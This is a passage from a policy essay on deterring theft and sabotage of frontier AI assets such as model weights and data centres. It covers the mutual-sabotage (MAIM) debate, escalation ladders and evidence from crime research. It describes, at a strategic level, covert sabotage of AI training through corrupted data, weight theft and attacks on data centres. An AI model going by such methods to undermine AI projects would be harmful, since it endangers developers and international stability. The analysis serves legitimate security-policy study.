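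The alternative is persistent engagement, in which the defender conducts cyber operations continuously instead of waiting to retaliate. This still involves penalizing opponents. According to the research firm NSI (2020), the approach assumes that sharp but temporary and reversible rebukes will change an opponent's view of how worthwhile further attacks are. The firm also considers a powerful cyber force unpersuasive if it looks threatening but does not act.

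The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Nuclear deterrence has to prevent every attack. Nye compares cyber deterrence to the deterrence of crime, which is useful even though many crimes still happen. Gekker and colleagues have a similarly modest aim of making attacks less frequent and less severe.

The remaining disagreement concerns attacks that fall short of war. In an essay for Lawfare, Fischerkeller and Harknett accept deterrence as the right basis for strategy in armed conflict and reserve persistent engagement for the competition below it. The Atlantic Council has published a similar judgement from the other side of the debate, that deterrence has limited the severity of cyber hostilities. Both camps can therefore expect a threat to help prevent an attack that wrecks a data centre. They disagree about theft, where Gekker and colleagues most want to fill the gap.

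Persistent engagement has a weakness when the target is a set of model weights. An article in War on the Rocks argues that states in cyberspace more often present each other with accomplished facts than bargain by threat. Copied weights are such a fact, and although repeated rebukes may teach restraint to an intruder who keeps returning, they cannot undo the first successful theft. To prevent that theft, the defender would have to disrupt the intruder beforehand, which is closer to denial than to punishment.

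The evidence does not settle the argument. Hurel and Mott (2025) find it unclear whether deterrence measures have meaningfully reduced the number or severity of cyber incidents against critical infrastructure. In *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, Soesanto attributes the debate's slow progress largely to researchers' lack of access to operational data. Even apparent successes are ambiguous. Eight days before the 2016 election, the United States reportedly used a hotline to warn Russia about its hacking. Russian activity seemed to slow, and the Obama administration claimed a success for deterrence, but critics thought the Russians had already got most of what they wanted.

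### Advertising the target

Gekker and colleagues warn that their proposal could backfire, because a government that names AI assets as strategic may tell adversaries that these assets are valuable and poorly protected.

A declared threat can backfire if it also convinces the attacker that the target is more valuable. In the earlier example, the attacker had a 60 per cent chance of winning a prize of 100, the attack cost 20 and the expected penalty was 15, leaving an expected gain of 25. Suppose a declaration doubles the expected penalty to 30 but also convinces the attacker that the prize is worth 130. The expected gain rises to 28, so the attack becomes slightly more attractive. If the defender has already hardened the target, so that the chance of success is 35 per cent and the attack costs 30, the same declaration lowers the expected result from −10 to −14.5. Any increase in the prize's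 value adds less to the expected gain when success is less likely, so a government takes less risk in advertising a well-protected asset.

The strongest adversaries would probably learn the least from a declared threat about which AI assets are valuable. American intelligence agencies reported in 2024 that foreign services already treated AI as a priority target, and China almost certainly knows what model weights are worth. A smaller state or a criminal group might learn more. Careful wording can reduce this risk. A government could condemn acts, such as stealing weights, without listing companies or sites. It could also declare that data centres fall under the existing proposal, which a United Nations expert group took up in 2015, that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime.

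### What governments had declared by late 2026

The United States appears to have made no declaration of this kind by the end of November 2026, though it is less certain that no other government has. American policy does contain a general warning. In 2011 the White House reserved the right to answer cyberattacks with "all necessary means", including military and economic ones. A state that destroyed a data centre by hacking therefore could not assume it would escape retaliation, but one that copied a model would have less indication of how the United States would respond.

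The measures of 2026 mostly concern protection. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI that directs the national security agencies to guard the most advanced models and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*. The FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also received orders to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, DiMolfetta adds. These are instructions to American officials, so a foreign government would have to guess what they mean for an attacker.

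The US government has been more explicit about punishing criminals. Mondaq's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Private-Sector Offensive Cyber Operations Against Transnational Criminal Organizations* (2026) describes a programme, created on 12 August, under which vetted American companies may, under federal control, break into and disrupt the networks of foreign criminal groups. The programme could be used against a gang that attacked an AI developer, but it is not specific to AI assets and its stated targets are criminal organisations.

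In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a company conference room. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and chair of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to catch up with the United States. He did not call it state-sponsored, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The force set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure protection, and law enforcement. Asked about the wider risks to digital infrastructure, Clayton said the country was "focused on hardening those systems" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*).

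In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, dated 30 November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) still urged Washington to treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision.

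## The case for leaving AI projects open to sabotage

Where superintelligence is concerned, Hendrycks and colleagues reject the assumption behind calls to secure American AI companies, which is that the country is safer if attacks on them fail. Their proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), depends on each great power staying able to wreck a rival's attempt at superintelligence, and strong defences would take that ability away.

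### How mutual sabotage would work

A state that alone possessed superintelligence might develop military technology its rivals could not counter, such as sensors that reveal hidden submarines or missile defences that block nuclear retaliation. The rivals would then depend on its goodwill. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals have reason to stop such a project whether or not its owners can control the system. They also think stopping it is relatively easy, because the project needs huge data centres that nobody can currently defend against hypersonic missiles. A government that understands this will expect its rivals to stop any project they find intolerable.

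They most want to deter an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year, so a small lead could quickly become a commanding one.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses that a rival could climb:

1. Espionage: agents read developers' messages and break into their phones.
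2. Covert sabotage: hackers or insiders steal model weights, corrupt training data or make chips fail more often.
3. Overt cyberattack: hackers delete code, or disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Physical attack: the rival strikes data centres or their power plants.
5. Wider hostilities: the rival attacks many data centres at once or threatens assets unconnected with AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because cyberattacks on training could go unnoticed. Training runs have unpredictable results even when nothing is wrong, so developers may blame a disappointing model on bad luck.

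Governments would still have to maintain the balance. They would explain their escalation ladders to each other, so that nobody mistook limited sabotage for the start of a war. They would stop smugglers from getting AI chips to extremists, who may not respond to threats, and improve their cyberattacks so that they didn't need missiles. They would build data centres far from cities. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service for customers, and AI inspectors might eventually protect company secrets by reporting only whether a site complied. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a way to gain time for such arrangements, and don't expect it to last for decades.

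### Denial that turns into punishment

Under MAIM, the saboteur deters the country building superintelligence. Sabotage is deterrence by denial because it makes the project unlikely to succeed, while a threat against assets unrelated to AI is deterrence by punishment.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, doubts that the threat of sabotage alone would deter a state. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project, and that delay is a weak deterrent when success could bring world dominance. As an invented example, suppose superintelligence is worth 1,000 to a state and the project costs 100. If sabotage is the only danger, the project is worth attempting unless sabotage succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. If the rival is also certain to destroy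 other assets worth 400, that threshold falls to 50 per cent. A saboteur with mediocre tools therefore has to threaten punishment as well, which carries a greater risk of war.

MIRI gives several reasons to expect mediocre results from sabotage. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can restore a copy saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams have often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides have carried on more slowly. MIRI's analyst had not seen a game in which sabotage stopped development, but acknowledged that the sample was small. The delay from a physical strike would depend on how much computing power survived elsewhere.

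In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that threats of sabotage may not deter a state from continuing its AI programme. Halting the programme would lose it roughly as much as having a rival destroy it, so the state may as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that threats would still be useful. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its rivals could threaten the riskiest methods to push it towards safer ones.

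This reply is more modest than the original proposal, because slowing a project is not the same as deterring it. It also depends on the threatened state hardening its project, which Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid.

### Why strong defences could be dangerous

Hendrycks and colleagues base their argument against hardening on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. A country that could block retaliation might have been tempted to strike first. By analogy, they argue, governments should agree not to fortify large AI data centres, because even a rumour of fortification could convince a rival that a bid for dominance had begun. If a state hardened its data centres and also refused to negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat this as ample confirmation of hostile intentions.

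Mazarr drew the opposite lesson from the same period when he proposed Resilient Equilibrium. Both lessons are reasonable for nuclear weapons, because hidden submarines protected the power to retaliate and missile defences threatened it. Mazarr treats a protected AI industry like the submarines, while Hendrycks and colleagues treat a protected superintelligence project like the missile defences. Which comparison is better depends on whether such a project would let its owner disarm other countries, and nobody knows whether it would.

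Leaving a project open to rivals makes it harder to keep thieves out. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say that mutual sabotage largely requires security strong enough to keep AI from spreading to non-state actors, but weak enough for governments to watch and sabotage each other. They prefer an international halt to this arrangement.

The range of security that keeps out criminals but still lets China sabotage a project may be narrow. Some hostile governments are more capable than a criminal gang but less capable than the Chinese intelligence services, and a weakness left for China might let them in too. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that North Korea has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. They also expect AI to give novices skills that only experts and states have today, so a weakness that is safe to leave one year may let in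 criminals the next.

A more selective option is to give a particular rival access by agreement and lock everyone else out. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, and Barnett and Scher ask what a "palatable and viable version" of planting bombs under each other's data centres would be. But such access has to be negotiated, whereas one attraction of MAIM was that its basic form needed no treaty.

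In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider what happens if AI projects become very secure. Large projects may use many AI systems to find and repair software flaws, and better surveillance may expose saboteurs. If hacking and covert sabotage stop working, rivals can threaten only a missile attack, a situation they call "dangerously unstable". A government might wrongly conclude that a data centre was training its rival's best model, bomb it and risk nuclear war. The danger could arise even if only some rivals lost their other options.

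Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument depends on what a government does when its hackers fail. Good cybersecurity stops a government that would never fire missiles over an AI project, but it takes away the safer options of one that would fire them before accepting defeat. Despite this risk, they do not reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot tell which risk is greater. They expect any such deterrence to be temporary, since better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary.

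### The closing window

Some defences take years to build. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, putting a data centre deep underground can take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival that expects the finished site to be out of reach has a reason to attack during construction.

That would be a preventive attack, and a promise is unlikely to avert it. Both sides might prefer a bargain in which the stronger state promised to leave the weaker one alone, but nothing would hold the stronger state to its promise once it was dominant. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Delaney's review of the MAIM debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), suggests a partial remedy. The United States could give its AI systems a rule that forbids helping to overthrow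 foreign governments, and require them to block any attempt to build a system without the rule. Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint.

Hardening might bring an attack forward, as the determined attacker from the earlier table shows. That attacker gained 400 by stopping the project, and its expected net gain was 205 against an unprotected target and 95 against a hardened one. Suppose there is only a 30 per cent chance that the project will prove dangerous, and that stopping a harmless project gains nothing. An attacker that waits will attack only if the danger becomes clear, while one that attacks at once bears the full cost of 35, including the expected penalty, even if the project is harmless.

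| The rival's choice | No hardening planned | Hardening under way |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, and attack only if the project proves dangerous | 0.3 × 205 = 61.5 | 0.3 × 95 = 28.5 |
| Attack at once | (0.3 × 0.6 × 400) − 35 = 37 | 37 |

Without hardening, the rival does better by waiting. If it expects hardening that would more than halve its gain from attacking later, it does better by attacking immediately. Waiting becomes better again if the defender raises the expected penalty for any attack from 15 to more than about 27. Hardening quickly and secretly also helps. A company may be able to repair its software before a rival notices, but a government can hardly hide that it is building an enormous bunker.

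The example assumes that a waiting rival will see the danger in time. If the chance of that is below about 60 per cent, the rival does better to attack at once, even when nobody plans to harden anything. Concealment can therefore provoke an early attack, just as hardening can.

Governments have had such opportunities before and not acted. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both became nuclear powers.

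*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios for how AGI might lead to preventive war. It concludes that war is unlikely, but that a country is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions. MAIM is mainly concerned with a country that falls behind and attacks the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the more likely attacker is a leader that already has AGI and wants to stop others from getting it. In that case, the weaker country's unfinished defences would invite an attack.

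Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the beliefs that might persuade the United States to race to build superintelligence also imply a higher risk of conflict between great powers. Those beliefs are that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Because the argument starts from these beliefs, the overall probability of war could still be low if few leaders hold them strongly enough to fight.

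### Where to draw the line

Threats of sabotage can restrain a rival only if it has some idea of what would trigger an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast such threats with nuclear deterrence, where a launch is unmistakable. AI development is gradual, so a country can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

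MIRI also objects to Hendrycks's proposed threshold of fully automated AI research. Once AI systems can do it, very little time may remain to respond. An earlier threshold would be difficult to define, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming probably gets better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict a new model's abilities, and those abilities can grow after training when someone gives the model new tools.

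Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also argue that a threshold doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

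That example is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. A nationwide blackout would also be sudden and obvious to everyone, unlike gradual progress in a laboratory. Hendrycks and Khoja give a better answer when they suggest that early, mild sabotage could show a rival that it had gone too far. But the rival would have to recognise the sabotage. If its developers blamed a failed training run on bad luck, they would learn nothing about the threshold.

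### What a rival can see

Mutual sabotage also requires governments to know what their rivals are doing. Barnett and Scher say other countries must detect and respond to an attempt within the breakout time, which is the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Wildeford and Delaney expect this to become harder if developers hide data centres or spread training across many sites. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine intelligence on a rival good enough to justify starting a war.

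Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a government could use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI points out that this is circular, because the government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The government could avoid this problem by threatening something easier to find, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, but states have reason to resist such blackmail.

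Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also say that security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax. Hendrycks and colleagues had claimed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that one unknown flaw in the messaging service Slack or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on projects at most AI companies.

Ignorance is dangerous in any race, but a government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects is under more pressure to act on a mistaken report than one that has made no such promise. Better spying would only partly solve the problem, because stolen messages show what a company's staff believe about their next model, and the staff may be wrong.

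### Whether sabotage would stay limited

Fear of retaliation may deter a saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. A physical attack would be even more dangerous. Delaney adds that the United States could not be sure an incoming long-range Chinese missile was non-nuclear, and Mazarr thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

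Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the coercive act is the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the comparison is weak evidence about sabotage between nuclear powers.

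Their stronger reply is that a ladder lets each side show its resolve by degrees and gives both a chance to stop. The war games MIRI describes modestly support this, because the teams often settled into repeated covert sabotage. An anonymous reader of Delaney's review suggests this may be because sabotaging the other side's project in return gives an angry government an outlet short of war. But such an exchange may not last. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that each side will run out of methods as the other repairs the weaknesses those methods exploit.

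### One estimate and two opposed programmes

Delaney breaks the forecast that MAIM will restrain the United States into three claims and gives each a rough probability:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
- If so, China will take action that delays American AI development by at least six months (60 per cent).
- If both are true, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent).

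Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. Each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true, so the calculation does not require the claims to be independent, though Delaney says they largely are. The result is the chance that threats or acts of sabotage slow AI development by at least six months. It does not measure whether the standoff would last or be a good thing.

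The same figures give a 17 per cent chance that China sabotages American projects effectively and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Not every such case would end in war, since the United States might continue its projects at better-protected sites. But MAIM would lead to a confrontation in two cases for every three in which it works as its proponents hope.

These numbers are one analyst's judgements, and others differ widely. The anonymous reader included low-level sabotage such as hacking and put the three probabilities at 90, 95 and 70 per cent, or about 60 per cent overall, but gave only a 20 per cent chance that China would carry out direct strikes. Another reader thought 70 per cent was far too high for the first claim, because Chinese leaders would be unlikely to feel so sure of losing power.

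Delaney then recommends policies for a government that prefers mutual sabotage and for one that prefers an American victory in the race. In the table, SL5 is the highest level on a RAND scale of protection for model weights, meant to withstand the top operations of the most capable states.

| | To preserve mutual sabotage | To win the race |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Build data centres in remote places and stop short of SL5 | Harden data centres and spread training across sites |
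| Chinese beliefs | Make China more worried about the dangers of racing | Convince China that the United States will not use superintelligence to crush it |
| Military preparation | Plan ways to halt a rival's AI development | Commit credibly to severe retaliation for sabotage |

Under either programme, a government could support measures such as better ways to verify agreements and more research on keeping AI systems under control. But it must choose between pursuing SL5 and stopping short of it. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy close to the second programme that also hides the state of American AI from rivals. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without agreed thresholds.

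The second programme depends on its parts working together, because hardening without a threat of retaliation could prompt an earlier attack. The American measures of 2026 were mostly protective.

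## What crime, terrorism and computer intrusion show about protection and penalties

Most of the measured evidence on how attackers respond to protection and penalties comes from outside AI. Researchers have studied hijackers, car thieves, burglars and people who break into computers, usually by comparing attacks before and after a new lock, law or police operation. A car thief resembles a foreign intelligence service only in some respects, so how far each study applies to AI depends on its details.

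### Metal detectors, embassies and the raid on Libya

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. The economist Walter Enders suspected that the detectors had other effects too. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, he compares terrorist groups to firms with limited resources. If one kind of attack becomes harder to carry out, a rational group will switch to a similar kind.

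Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested this with quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, a statistical model in which the number of kidnappings in one quarter, for example, can depend on earlier numbers of kidnappings, hijackings and other attacks. With it, they tested for changes after each of six policies began, including changes in attacks that the policy was not meant to prevent. The table gives their results for three of the policies.

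| Policy | Attacks that fell | Attacks that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Metal detectors in airports | Hijackings and diplomatic incidents | Kidnappings, armed sieges with hostages, assassinations |
| Fortified embassies | Armed sieges with hostages | Assassinations |
| President Reagan's "get tough" policy (two laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986) | No noticeable long-term effect | No noticeable long-term effect |

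An earlier comparison of four policies by Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) also found that metal detectors were the most successful.

These results favour protection over punishment, but they compare metal detectors that operated every day with a raid that happened once. The raid also punished a government accused of sponsoring terrorists, and many of the groups in the data had no connection with Libya. The study is therefore good evidence that an isolated reprisal had little lasting effect, but weaker evidence about a threat that attackers expect a government to carry out every time. Metal detectors also carry a threat of punishment, because a passenger caught with a gun is likely to go to prison.

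A count of incidents can also be misleading when attackers switch between kinds of attack. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that terrorists who attacked people instead of buildings may have caused fewer incidents but greater harm to people. A developer that fortifies its data centres could face the same problem if attackers targeted its engineers instead.

A systematic review for Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures, and some signs that certain measures increase terrorism. It did find evidence that metal detectors reduce hijackings, though terrorists may switch to other kinds of attack.

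### Engine immobilisers

Car theft provides cleaner evidence because the European Union required engine immobilisers in new cars from October 1998, whether or not the owners were worried about thieves. An immobiliser blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the key is in the ignition, so a thief can't start the engine by joining wires. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20 per cent in 1994 to 100 per cent in 1998.

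In *The Engine Immobilizer* (2013), van Ours and Vollaard compared Dutch theft rates for 24 car models from 1995 to 2008. Manufacturers had fitted immobilisers to different models in different years, which helped separate their effect from the effects of a car's age and general crime trends. They estimated that an immobiliser cut a car's risk of theft by 72 per cent, while the risk for older cars without one rose by 26 per cent, although the second estimate was imprecise. The net reduction was therefore 46 per cent. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), lowered this to 40 per cent and put the cost of preventing one theft at 1,700 euros, for 34 devices at 50 euros each.

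The subtraction is only a rough guide, because total theft also depends on how many cars have immobilisers. If all cars start with the same risk and the two effects stay at 72 and 26 per cent, total theft falls by 23 per cent when half the cars have immobilisers. It falls by 62 per cent when nine in ten have them, because thieves have fewer easy cars to turn to. A security standard for a whole industry can therefore achieve much more than the same measure at a few firms.

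At first, thieves could get around the immobiliser only by stealing the keys, often from homes, restaurants or changing rooms, or by taking the car away on a truck. About ten years after the device was introduced, some learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key, but occasional thieves seldom had the technical knowledge to do this. Motorcycle theft kept falling throughout, so there was no obvious shift to stealing motorcycles instead.

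The study provides the least evidence about professionals who want a particular valuable object, a limitation that matters for AI. Its sample excluded sports cars and large luxury cars because they made up too little of the market, although thieves steal them relatively often.

The Dutch government also required burglary-proof windows and doors in homes built from 1999. In *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, van Ours and Vollaard found that the annual burglary rate in new homes fell by about a quarter, from 1.1 to 0.8 per cent. Burglars also seemed to avoid older, less protected homes close to the new ones, but the effect on older homes in general was unclear.

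### Visible and hidden protection

Dutch thieves could often guess whether a car had an immobiliser, because the number plate showed its age. Protection that attackers can recognise encourages them to choose another target. If they know that some targets are protected but can't tell which, every target becomes riskier to attack. Researchers could compare the two cases because one company sold the same device both with and without a way for thieves to tell who had it.

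Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car. After a theft, the police turn it on remotely and follow the signal. It lowers the thief's expected gain, because the police are more likely to recover the car, and it makes arrest more likely, but it doesn't make the car harder to take.

Nothing on the outside of a car showed whether it had Lojack, a tracking device that any owner in the United States could buy. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply in central cities after Lojack was introduced, and less sharply in the rest of the state. Rates of other crimes hardly changed. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), reports that car theft fell by 50 per cent in Boston and 35 per cent in Newark, though other changes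 in those cities may account for part of the fall. Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three devices in a central city prevented one theft a year. Police recovered 95 per cent of stolen cars that had Lojack, compared with roughly 60 per cent of all stolen cars, and made arrests three times as often as for cars without it.

Only about 2 per cent of cars had the device, but it could still have a large effect because thieves often sell repeatedly to workshops that break up cars for parts. If 2 per cent of stolen cars carry a transmitter, a workshop that buys 50 of them has a 64 per cent chance of receiving at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). That one car can lead the police to the whole operation. In Los Angeles, the device helped to close 53 workshops.

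In Mexico, Ford put Lojack in certain new models in four states and its dealers advertised the fact, so thieves could tell which cars to avoid. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records from 1999 to 2004 to compare the risk of theft before and after. The risk fell by 48 per cent for the protected cars, or about 119 thefts a year. In states without the programme, thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year, so almost a fifth of the reduction came from thefts moving to those states. Thefts of other models did not clearly rise, perhaps because many thieves were supplying parts for a particular car.

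Estimates of displacement can change greatly as researchers refine their methods. In a 2008 version of the Mexican study, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro concluded that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of those prevented. The published version estimated that share at 18 per cent.

Owners also buy too little hidden protection, because much of the benefit goes to others. Ayres and Levitt estimated that people who bought Lojack received less than 10 per cent of its total benefit, since their neighbours' cars became safer too. Owners can buy too much visible protection, because it benefits them but may divert thieves to other people.

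An AI developer could use both kinds. For example, it could announce that some of its files are decoys that trigger an alarm, without revealing which ones. The announcement could deter intruders who wouldn't have known about a secret alarm, and the decoys would still be hard to avoid because intruders couldn't tell which files they were.

### How often crime moves

The car studies found some displacement, but much less than the reduction in theft. Research on other crimes usually finds the same. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding in particular settings. Of the more than 570 checks for side effects in these evaluations, about 26 per cent showed signs of displacement and about 27 per cent showed the opposite,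 a diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell at places or times that the measure did not cover.

The 26 per cent figure is the share of checks that found any displacement, not the share of prevented crimes that happened elsewhere. Only 13 studies allowed the reviewers to compare the movement of crime between places with the original reduction. In those studies, displacement tended to be smaller than the reduction, so the measures still helped overall.

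A later review of larger areas, *Displacement of Crime and Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, covered 43 studies and also found that displacement was uncommon.

These reviews probably miss some displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that many of the evaluations were designed too weakly to support a confident conclusion, and that a few reported displacement or diffusion without providing data. Offenders may also move to places the researchers don't observe or to crimes that victims seldom report. *When Crime Moves* adds that journals tend to publish successful policing projects, which may leave failures unpublished.

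Researchers have paid particularly little attention to whether offenders change their methods. Only 49 of the 572 checks for displacement tabulated in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, or 9 per cent, were for changes of method. Yet Enders and Sandler found this kind of displacement among terrorists, and an AI developer has reason to fear it if an intruder who can't get through the network can approach an employee.

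When a target's security improves, career criminals and people who want money are more likely than opportunists to look for another target. Offenders also prefer places and methods they already know. Someone who steals the odd item from a local supermarket probably won't travel across town to steal from another, but a professional with a buyer waiting might.

### The chance of being caught

Research on ordinary crime provides fairly clear evidence that the certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Nagin, a criminologist who has reviewed the evidence several times, reaches this conclusion in *Deterrence*. It refines the older claim that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Punishment requires an arrest, a charge, a conviction and a sentence, and the evidence is strongest that arrest deters.

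*Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work by the US Justice Department's research agency, NIJ, calls the chance of being caught a "vastly more powerful" deterrent than the punishment. Longer sentences add little deterrence, partly because criminals know little about the sanctions for particular crimes.

The finding concerns changes to penalties in societies that already punish crime, so it doesn't imply that people would fear arrest if nothing happened afterwards. For most people, arrest is itself a penalty, because they can lose their job, their reputation and their freedom while they await trial. A foreign intelligence officer identified from thousands of miles away may lose none of these. For a state, the closest equivalent of arrest is attribution, which is a much weaker deterrent than arrest when it has no consequences.

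Nagin's conclusion supports advocates of punishment who want to spend more on finding people who attack AI systems, but not those who rely on threatening ever larger penalties. It also gives advocates of protection another reason to value detection.

### Computer intruders

Online attackers can work from abroad and try thousands of targets in a day, so results from car parks and airports may not apply to them. Two studies directly tested how threats and police action affect such attackers.

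Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up computers for intruders to break into and configured some to display a legal warning after a break-in. The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions, and the second used 502 computers and recorded 3,768. The warning shortened intrusions, but it didn't reduce their number or make intruders leave at once.

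Shorter intrusions could matter to an AI developer, because copying a large file of model weights takes time. But the machines in these experiments contained nothing of great value, so intruders gave up little by leaving early. The experiments also tested only a message, and intruders had no particular reason to think anyone would follow it up.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examined stronger action against booters, websites that charge a few tens of dollars a month to flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. The researchers combined five years of attack measurements with figures that booters published about their own business, and looked for changes after police interventions.

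Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect on the number of denial-of-service attacks. Closing a single booter, a service that sells these attacks, reduced them briefly. When a large hacking forum shut the section where booters advertised, attacks fell for 13 weeks. In December 2018 the FBI closed a group of booters and made arrests, and attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks. The broader actions probably worked better because customers could not simply switch to another seller.

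Arrests and closures happened together in the FBI operation, so the study can't show how much of the fall came from fear of punishment rather than the loss of the service. The weak effect of court cases suggests that the loss of the service mattered more. The market partly recovered within months, so police who want a lasting reduction may have to repeat such operations. Advocates of persistent engagement recommend a similar approach against states.

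Ransomware shows how attackers can adapt to redundancy. A gang that encrypts a company's files has little leverage if the company can restore them from a backup. Many gangs now copy the files first and threaten to publish them, which a backup can't prevent. Backups still let a hospital or factory resume work, which reduces the harm and the pressure to pay.

### What carries over to AI

The evidence supports basic protection against criminals and opportunists. Dutch car thieves and burglars did not replace every crime that better locks prevented with another, and there is no obvious reason why moderately skilled hackers would be more persistent against a well-protected AI company. The evidence also supports common standards across the industry, since protecting only a few firms leaves attackers more alternative targets.

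These results are harder to apply to AI because there are few leading developers. A car thief has millions of cars to choose from, and many thieves will give up if stealing becomes difficult, whereas a state that wants the best available model has only a handful of targets, all vulnerable to similar skills. If one developer hardens its systems, the state can target another whose model is a close substitute. If they all do, the state has to change its method, accept an inferior model or give up.

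Lojack is also a weaker guide when there are few targets. Hidden transmitters in 2 per cent of cars could expose a workshop that handled dozens of stolen cars, but a spy may need to steal only one set of model weights, and an alarm with a 2 per cent chance of catching that theft would make little difference.

Halving the number of attacks may not be enough when a single success would do great harm. Suppose attackers make 20 independent attempts a year to steal a model's weights, each with a 5 per cent chance of success. The chance of at least one theft is 64 per cent. If deterrence halves the number of attempts, as immobilisers roughly did for car theft, the chance is still 40 per cent. Halving car theft is a great achievement for a police force, but a developer whose weights must never reach a rival would still be in serious danger and would need defences that stop nearly every attempt.

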